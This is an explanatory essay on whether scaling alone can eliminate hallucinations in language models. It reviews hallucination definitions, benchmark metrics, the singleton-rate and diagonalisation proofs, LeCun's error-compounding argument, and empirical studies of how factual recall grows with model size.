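# Can scaling alone end hallucinations in language models, and where can corrective feedback come from?

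## What counts as a hallucination, and what does "scaling alone" mean?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none contained an "I don't know" or a request for more context.

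Developers have made language models much larger, and the models have become better at most tasks. Researchers disagree about whether growth alone will also stop models from making false statements. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the words "hallucination" and "scaling" to mean different things.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training algorithms adjust the weights when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. A language model's basic task is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token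 in its vocabulary. The program selects one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes an enormous body of text, and training raises the probability of whichever token actually came next. The procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false, so the model receives only "positive examples of fluent language", in the words of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). A large network learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If the date is missing from the training text, the network can still produce one in the right format, but it will very probably be wrong. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, they got three different dates, all incorrect.

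Post-training turns the pretrained network into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers to a set of questions. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, may come from software that tests code or from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning provides feedback on the model's own answers, including when they are bad.

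### Hallucinations and other errors

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Chatbots often answer without a source document, so the standard became whether an answer matches the facts of the world.

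These meanings can conflict. Suppose a user supplies a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues note that a summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies factual questions might not, because it is true.

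Their remedy is to make the designer of a test state the standard in advance. The designer specifies a reference world W, which fixes what is true; the part of W that the model can access; and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. A truth function then labels every claim in the output true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For example, "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for his novels of alienation and surrealism" describes the novels fairly, but it is a hallucination because Jon Fosse won the prize. Claims labelled unknown do not count. Usage still varies on this point, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also counts statements that look factual but that nobody can verify.

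To count as a hallucination, a false claim must also be presented as fact. *HalluScore* (2026), a test with human annotators, treats a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an ordinary error, so a wrong date after "I am not sure, but possibly" is not a hallucination.

Some other failures look similar but have different causes. For example, a model may contradict a document it was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. Researchers call this a failure of faithfulness. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the mistake, because the right information was in the prompt.

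A reasoning slip is a wrong inference from correct facts. For example, an answer might give the correct years of a person's birth and death but miscalculate their age at death. A reader can catch this error by redoing the arithmetic, without looking anything up.

A model whose training text ends in 2024 may name a minister who has since left office. *HalluLens* (2025) counts this as a factuality error rather than a hallucination, because it reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. A test that grades against today's facts will still mark the answer wrong. Training on newer text would fix the error, but training a larger network on the same text would not.

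### Four things that developers scale

"Scaling" can mean an increase in any of four quantities:

- **Parameters**, the number of adjustable weights in the network.
- **Training data**, usually counted in tokens.
- **Training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It rises with both the size of the network and the amount of text.
- **Computing time per answer**, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer.

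Much of the enthusiasm for scaling goes back to a 2020 OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In a critical commentary, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts the paper's main finding that performance followed a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these quantities cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Marcus objects that the paper measured success at predicting words, not comprehension. His objection also applies to hallucinations, because the measured error is an average over all tokens, and rare names and dates make up a small share of them. The average can therefore improve a good deal while the model's knowledge of obscure facts improves little.

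"Scaling alone" means increasing these four quantities without adding new information about which answers are wrong. Training a bigger network on more web pages is scaling alone. Reinforcement learning on graded answers does not count, however much computing it uses, because the grades are new information. The boundary is a little blurred, since web pages contain corrections and lists of common misconceptions. A model can learn something about falsehoods in general from these, but they don't include grades for its own answers.

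In commercial models, the effects of scale and feedback are hard to separate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Developers also commonly use reinforcement learning to teach models to use this extra computing well. If a new model makes fewer false statements than its predecessor, we can't tell from that alone whether scale or feedback caused the improvement.

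### How testers count hallucinations

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes one of the main measurements, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. The original test has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search or other tools, under an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as an abstention. Two of the measures are:

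Accuracy = correct / (correct + partial + wrong + abstained)

Hallucination rate = wrong / (partial + wrong + abstained)

Accuracy gives no credit for either an abstention or a wrong answer. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers and measures how often a model answers the remaining questions wrongly instead of abstaining.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two models each answer 100 questions, and neither gives a partial answer.

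| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Abstained | 5 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 25% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 26% | 11% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong / (partial + wrong + abstained) | 83% | 8% |

Model A is far more accurate than Model B, but its hallucination rate is ten times as high. B does better on every measure of error, though the size of its lead depends on the denominator. The share of all questions that get false answers measures how often users can expect a false answer when they ask something. Someone who already has an answer needs the share of given answers that are false. The hallucination rate describes how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge.

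The choice of denominator can even reverse a trend. Suppose a larger successor to model A gets 90 questions right and 9 wrong and abstains on 1. Its false answers drop from 25 to 9, so most users would say that it hallucinates less. But its hallucination rate under the AA-Omniscience formula rises from 83% to 90%, because it still guesses on nearly everything it does not know. OpenAI instead treats the share of all questions answered wrongly as the hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI reports rates of 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The AA-Omniscience formula would turn the same results into 99% and 33%.

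A low hallucination rate does not prove knowledge either, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. If model A withheld 50 of its answers, 30 right and 20 wrong, its results would match B's exactly. Its hallucination rate would fall from 83% to 8% with no change in what it had learned.

For this reason Jackson and colleagues also calculate a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions. On a scale from −100 to 100, model A gets 45 and model B gets 35, so A ranks higher despite making more errors. The order depends on the penalty for a mistake. If each wrong answer loses L points, A scores 70 − 25L and B scores 40 − 5L, so B ranks higher once L exceeds 1.5. That penalty may be low for a wrong drug dose but high for a wrong answer in a pub quiz. The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. In Artificial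 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

How well a model chooses which answers to withhold depends on its calibration, the agreement between its stated or implied probabilities and how often it is right. If a calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to a thousand answers, about 800 of them are correct. Calibration does not require much knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how sure it is. A calibrated model that is 60% confident on every question will still make false statements about 40% of the time unless it expresses its doubt or abstains.

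### The dispute in outline

Some expect hallucinations to all but disappear as models grow. *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, published in early 2025 by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, fits a line to the hallucination rates of 62 models and finds a drop of three percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The line reaches zero at about 10 trillion parameters, a size Nielsen expected models to reach around 2027. He did not believe the rate would literally fall to zero, but he thought the remaining hallucinations would be insignificant in most domains. Others think the fault is built into the method. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a seminar at New York University on 10 September 2025 that auto-regressive LLMs "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI,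 thinks much depends on feedback. He argued in a Berkeley lecture on 19 April 2023 that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to express uncertainty. The lecture is presented in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* and summarised by The Decoder. These positions overlap more than they first appear to. OpenAI, for instance, holds that no model of any size will reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, but also that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain.

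## Do the mathematical proofs show that hallucinations cannot be scaled away?

Three mathematical arguments support the view that no amount of scaling will end hallucinations. The most developed is statistical and concerns facts that barely appear in the training text. Another comes from computability theory, which studies what computer programs can calculate. The third, LeCun's, concerns the way models write one token after another. Only the statistical argument gives an error rate for a given body of training text, and that rate applies to pretrained models rather than to finished assistants.

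### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a pretrained model's error rate on certain facts depends on how many of those facts appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues later derived a version of this result from a more general theorem that compares writing statements with judging whether statements are valid.

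In the judging task, a classifier has to label each item "valid" or "invalid". Half the items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

Nobody needs to build this classifier, because any language model can serve as one. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it is enough to choose a cut-off and accept the statements whose probability lies above it. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the classifier accepts a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. The theorem then links the model's errors as a writer to its errors as a judge:

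err ≥ 2 × misclassification − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the share of the model's own statements that are false.
- **misclassification** is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly.
- **|V|** is the number of valid statements and **|E|** the number of plausible falsehoods. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For a model that answers questions, |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones.
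- **δ** (delta) is a mismatch between the model and its training text. Take all the statements above the cut-off. The model gives them a certain total probability, and they make up a certain share of the training text. δ is the difference between these two numbers.

The proof of the theorem considers the two mistakes that the classifier can make. The first is to accept a falsehood. The |E| falsehoods make up half of the test in equal shares, so each is 1/(2|E|) of it. The classifier accepts only statements that the model writes with a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes each accepted falsehood more than twice as often as that falsehood appears in the test.

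The second mistake is to reject a true statement. Suppose the true statements below the cut-off make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. There are only |V| true statements, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can account for very little of that 30%, and falsehoods must make up the rest. For both kinds of mistake, the model's error rate is about twice the classifier's.

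An extreme example shows how tight the bound can be. A model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It therefore mislabels only the true date, which makes up half of the test. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. According to the theorem, the error rate is at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

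The comparison with classifiers is useful because researchers have studied for decades why classifiers fail. One cause is a model that is too simple for its task. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that it gets at least half of such sentences wrong. Scaling fixes this kind of error, because a larger model can take in the whole sentence.

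### Facts that appear only once

The other cause is the absence of any pattern to learn, as with a stranger's birthday that is missing from the training text. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors by treating the missing date as if it were picked at random after training, since the training text contains no information about it. Any classifier will then be right about such dates only half of the time on average. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least half the share of questions that the training text leaves unanswered, and the factor of 2 in the theorem doubles this bound to the full share.

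To estimate the unanswered share, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine a birdwatcher who writes down every bird she sees. If a fifth of her entries are species that appear only once in the notebook, then about a fifth of her future sightings will be of species she has not yet recorded. For training text, the corresponding number is the singleton rate (sr), the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once in the data. With a probability of at least 99%:

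err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance variation in the training sample.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements about birthdays, 20% of the statements are singletons, and δ is zero:

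| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.2000 |
| Minus 2/364 | −0.0055 |
| Minus (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 | −0.0146 |
| Minus δ | 0 |
| Lowest possible error rate | about 0.180 |

At least 18% of the model's responses about birthdays would be false, even though every statement in the training data was true. The allowance for luck lowers this minimum much more in smaller samples. With a million statements the minimum falls to about 8%, and with 100,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum at all.

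Kalai and colleagues also describe a program whose error rate is close to the floor, so no one can prove a much higher floor under the same assumptions. The program repeats the birthdays it has seen. For everyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the source of the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. Its δ is zero, and its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. In the example, this bound is 20.1%.

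Neither formula includes the number of parameters or the amount of training compute. The lower bound applies to any method of learning from the N examples, so it is the same for a network with a hundred times as many parameters.

More data can lower the floor, but only if the new text repeats rare facts faster than it introduces new ones. In the example, 20 million of the 100 million statements are singletons. Suppose developers collect another 100 million statements. If these repeat 10 million of the old singletons and mention 30 million new people once each, there are 40 million singletons among 200 million statements, and the rate is still 20%. If they repeat 15 million old singletons and add only 5 million new ones, the rate drops to 5%. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Copying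 the same pages several times would lower the count of singletons, but it would not help, because the theorem assumes independent examples and copies contain no new facts.

The minimum hallucination rate also differs greatly between kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts are singletons, a calibrated model will fabricate about half of the posts it writes of this kind. Country capitals appear repeatedly, so their singleton rate is practically zero and the theorem sets no minimum for them, and in practice models rarely get them wrong.

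Books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, such as catalogues, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suspect that the networks lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. If so, a larger network should help. The theorem sets a minimum hallucination rate for rare, arbitrary facts, but how far scaling can reduce other errors has to be measured.

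The theorem assumes training text without falsehoods, but real training text contains them, which should push the error rate above the floor. Real facts are also rarely as patternless as the theorem requires. Someone who eats the same lunch every day is predictable, and Kalai and Vempala accept that regularities like this could bring the true minimum below their bound. The floor is an average that weights questions by how often they come up in the training text, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people will see more errors than that, and one who asks about capitals will see fewer.

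### A world in which every model is wrong

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a much broader conclusion without using statistics. They define a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates in that world if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. They ask whether any model could learn to avoid errors in every such world.

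Their proof that none can uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to compare infinite sets. Number all the models in some broad class, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number all possible questions. Then write every model's answer to every question in a table. An invented table might begin like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
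|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The last row is chosen to contradict the bold diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. A larger model or one with more training data also gets at least one question wrong, because it is already on the list.

The argument can be refined so that every model makes infinitely many errors. Let the correct answer to question 5 differ from the answers that the first five models give, the correct answer to question 6 from those of the first six, and so on. When answers are free text, there is always another string to choose. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

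Xu and colleagues also apply their reasoning to specific tasks. The time that current language models need grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Making the network bigger by adding layers doesn't change this. Some tasks need much more time than that. For example, a two-letter alphabet has over 10¹⁵ strings of 50 characters, and no such model can list every string of length n once n is large enough.

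In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) combine these results with limits on memory, reasoning and retrieval into a general case against scaling. One of their examples is the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a language model got only finitely many cases wrong, adding a list of corrections would give a program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible. The model must therefore make infinitely many errors. However, the proof assumes that the model must always answer yes or no and cannot say "I don't know."

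These theorems are correct, but they have little bearing on how often people will encounter false statements. Diagonalisation starts with the models and then constructs a set of truths that contradicts them. The same method would work against a pocket calculator, by constructing a world where the right answer to some sum differs from the one the calculator displays. So every model fails in some conceivable world. Xu and colleagues conclude that every model also fails in the real world, because the formal world is part of it, but they do not show that the facts people ask about resemble the constructed truths.

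Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version of it. They object that it counts questions without weighting them by how often each comes up. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but people run into one only about once in a million questions.

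Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, for any set of truths and any fixed pattern of questions, there is a training method that brings the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes, given enough correct examples. The method memorises its training data and looks up the answers, so it needs to have seen almost every question that people are likely to ask. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They also prove that no method can work with much less data unless it makes assumptions about language.

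This result shows that diagonalisation can't be the reason a chatbot gets an ordinary question wrong, so the cause must lie in the data or the training method. It doesn't guarantee that more data will stop real models from hallucinating. The result is also compatible with the singleton bound. If the stock of questions is fixed, a large enough sample will include nearly all the questions people ask, and the singleton rate will approach zero, though the sample may have to be enormous.

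Suzuki and colleagues assume that future questions will follow the same pattern as the training data. Bowen Xu (2025) rejects this assumption in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. He agrees that hallucinations are inevitable but disagrees with the diagonal proof, partly because it treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. He argues instead that induction can fail, because no finite experience guarantees that a pattern will hold in new cases. He compares language models to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that this will always continue, until the day the farmer slaughters it. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other unless one assumes something about the cases to come.

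He distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalisation, where it extends a pattern too far. Further training can correct false memorisation, but he considers false generalisation inevitable. This is a persuasive argument that errors can't be ruled out, and it applies to people as much as to machines. But it doesn't establish how often they occur, since it fits a model that generalises wrongly once in a million answers as well as one that does so in every conversation.

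### Small errors in long answers

LeCun's argument also covers answers about well-known facts. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a reply to this argument, calculates that with an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. At 1,000 tokens the figure is 0.004%. On a slide from the New York University seminar, quoted by PPC Land, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

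Even if the formula were right, it would not show that scaling is futile, because it sets no lower limit on e. If training a larger model cuts e to a tenth, answers can be about ten times as long and just as reliable. The formula does imply that long answers require very low error rates. For a 1,000-token answer to be correct 90% of the time, the model can make only roughly one error per 10,000 tokens.

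The formula also depends on two assumptions, and the first is that errors are independent. LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). If errors cluster, the same average rate affects far fewer answers. For example, an error rate of 1% per token could mean that one answer in a hundred is entirely wrong and the other 99 have no errors.

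*Beyond Exponential Decay* divides tokens into two groups. A few key tokens carry the decisions in an answer, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the other tokens are practically always right. The whole answer is then correct 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate. If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, as it might in a list of dates, accuracy still declines exponentially, but more slowly.

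The second assumption is that a model can't recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent formal version of the argument, explicitly assumes that extending an answer never brings it closer to the correct one. But models do revise their answers partway through, and a reader who sees a wrong result followed by a correction still ends up with the right one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats whether the two assumptions hold as an empirical question, especially for systems in which a verifier checks the output. Recovery is probably easier for some errors than for others. A model can detect an arithmetic error by redoing the sum, but it can't detect a wrong birthday from the rest of its answer.

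There is also a more basic objection to blaming the token-by-token method. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that any probability distribution over whole texts can be broken down into probabilities for each next token, so a system that writes one token at a time could, in principle, produce perfect answers. The same paper notes that this defence concerns what such a system can express, not how well a trained model performs. Kalai and Vempala's bound does not depend on the order in which a system writes. If LeCun's redesigned system were fitted to text just as closely, it would face the same minimum hallucination rate on rare facts.

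### How a model can escape the floor

The inequality of Kalai and colleagues holds for every language model, including assistants, but it is a weak constraint unless δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave the statements above the cut-off too little total probability, raising all of their probabilities by the same small factor and lowering the others to compensate would improve its predictions of the training text. Training keeps making such improvements until none are left, so a flexible enough model ends up with a δ close to zero.

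A model that abstains has a large δ. The earlier model, which knows nothing about one person's birthday, could always reply "I don't know", although the training text always gives a date. The classifier would still reject the true date, so it would still mislabel half of the test. But "I don't know" would have a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in the training text, so δ would be 1. The bound would then be 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is below zero and therefore consistent with the model's actual error rate of zero.

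For this reason, Kalai and colleagues write that assistants should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration in the sense of δ, a match with the training text. An assistant that abstains more often departs from that text but can still judge correctly how likely its answers are to be right. Post-training seems to change calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning weakened the match.

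Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's 2025 preprint goes further and limits inevitability to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Its counterexample is a program that looks up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates, although its accuracy is far below 100%. No model can reach 100% accuracy, because some answers, such as certain people's birthdays, are not public.

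Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and their theorem excludes models that can consult outside sources of knowledge. Bowen Xu replies that a machine that only repeats what it has stored is not worth having. Someone who has learned that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 without having seen the answer. He is right that a model that abstained from every new question would give up too much. But a model could answer the new questions that follow from a rule and abstain from the rest.

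Declining to guess at arbitrary facts loses very little accuracy. The program that nearly reaches the floor in the birthday example guesses on about 20% of questions, and only one guess in 365 is right. If it said "I don't know" instead, its error rate would drop from about 20% to zero, and its accuracy would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points. A test that counts only correct answers would still rank the guessing version higher. The program can easily tell when to abstain because it stores a list of every birthday in its training data. A neural network has no such list, so it must estimate whether the date it would give is one it learned or one it made up.

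## What happens to factual errors as models grow?

The singleton bound gives a minimum rate for errors on rare, arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show how quickly other errors disappear as networks get larger. Invented references are a good test case because Kalai and Vempala suspected that networks lacked the capacity to store so many titles. Researchers have since measured how well models of different sizes recall references and other facts, and how often the models answer instead of declining when they lack the information.

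### Recall rises with the logarithm of size

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the database OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with what it found. Matching fields raised the reference's authenticity score and contradicted fields lowered it. Multiplying this score by a score for relevance to the topic gave a "quality" between 0 and 1.

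The main analysis covered 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Average quality rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 79% of the variation between models (R² = 0.79).

When quality rises log-linearly with model size, each equal gain requires multiplying the size by the same factor, so each takes a larger increase than the last. In Meta's Llama family, quality rises by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in parameters, so a gain of 0.1 takes a network about 2.8 times as large. If a network with 10 billion parameters scores 0.3, a score of 0.4 takes about 28 billion, 0.5 takes about 78 billion and 0.7 takes more than 600 billion. Training compute can grow even faster, since a network ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, needs about a hundred times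 as many operations.

The smallest models hardly recall references and instead fill in templates. SourceVerify could verify 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced. Eight of the model's nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic. Larger models do much better. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63% from one with 70 billion and 72% from one with 405 billion. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then to 13%.

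How much people have written about a topic also matters. Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to the 384 combinations of model and topic:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, used as a proxy for the unknown amount of training text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) makes quality follow an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a quality of 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.46 on one with 100,000. To reach 0.46 on the smaller topic, the model would need about twice as many parameters. Size and topic together account for 60% of the variation in quality across these combinations.

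The researchers' explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has independent dimensions, so their representations overlap and each one adds a little noise when the network retrieves another. The network recalls a concept when the concept's signal exceeds this noise. Frequent repetition in the training text strengthens the signal, and a larger network has less noise because it has more dimensions. The typical overlap between two concepts is about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions, so quadrupling the dimensions halves the overlap. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

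On this account, larger models should reach further into obscure literature, and they do. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, still scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far outside the range they tested. A topic with 32 works also has few correct references to name, so a larger network might not close the gap completely. Nielsen's straight line, which reaches zero hallucinations at 10 trillion parameters, doesn't account for this flattening or for differences between topics.

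Many factors besides size also affect the scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, scored 0.05. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower than the older Llama 3.1 70B. Hermes, a fine-tuned version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, had an authenticity score of 0.88, against 0.78 for the version without this fine-tuning. That difference is larger than the one between Llama 3.1 70B and the 405-billion-parameter model.

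One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so the other four checked it against human judgement. The service agreed with human raters on 94.4% of ratings. It never classified an invented reference as real, but it missed 17 real ones, all of which contained a mistake. The prompt is a more important limitation for the study of hallucinations. It required ten references and forbade commentary, so models had little opportunity to abstain and mostly invented what they could not recall.

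### Newer models of the same size know no more

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a similar relationship for a wider range of facts. Its test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known computer scientists. The study included 93 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in their accuracy.

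Li set out to estimate the size of commercial models from the facts they can recall. Li reasons that a network has to store an arbitrary fact somewhere. Specifying a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, and earlier experiments suggest that a network can store two to four bits per parameter, so the year occupies at least two to five parameters. Better reasoning doesn't reduce this number, because the year can't be deduced from anything else the model stores.

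Small models have improved rapidly on other tests. Under a trend called the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to facts, accuracy on Li's questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of equal size. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training methods have improved small models' reasoning, but they have not noticeably increased the number of obscure facts that a network of a given size can store.

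Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, provide further evidence that storage is the constraint. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts these models' knowledge better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). When Smith and colleagues counted all the parameters, such models also fit the trend.

The relationship in Li's study is probably less tidy than the very close fit suggests, because Li removed questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. Li considered these questions probably ambiguous, but removing them also removes cases in which knowledge doesn't increase with capability. The estimates for individual models are also rough, with a margin of about a factor of three in either direction. Li scores wrong answers and abstentions the same way, so the accuracy figures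 don't show how often models invent an answer.

### The price of learning a known set of facts

Neither study could inspect the training data, so neither could tell whether a model failed to name a book because it lacked the capacity to store the title or because the title was never in that data. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron et al., 2024) removed this ambiguity by training models of increasing size on text made from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". The researchers therefore knew every fact in each model's training data and counted only errors on those facts.

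When the set of training facts was fixed, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. However, reducing the hallucination rate to 5% or lower required a model about ten times the compute-optimal size, which is the size that predicts text best for a given amount of training compute. A developer who aims for the lowest average prediction error will therefore end up with a model that still gets many of its training facts wrong.

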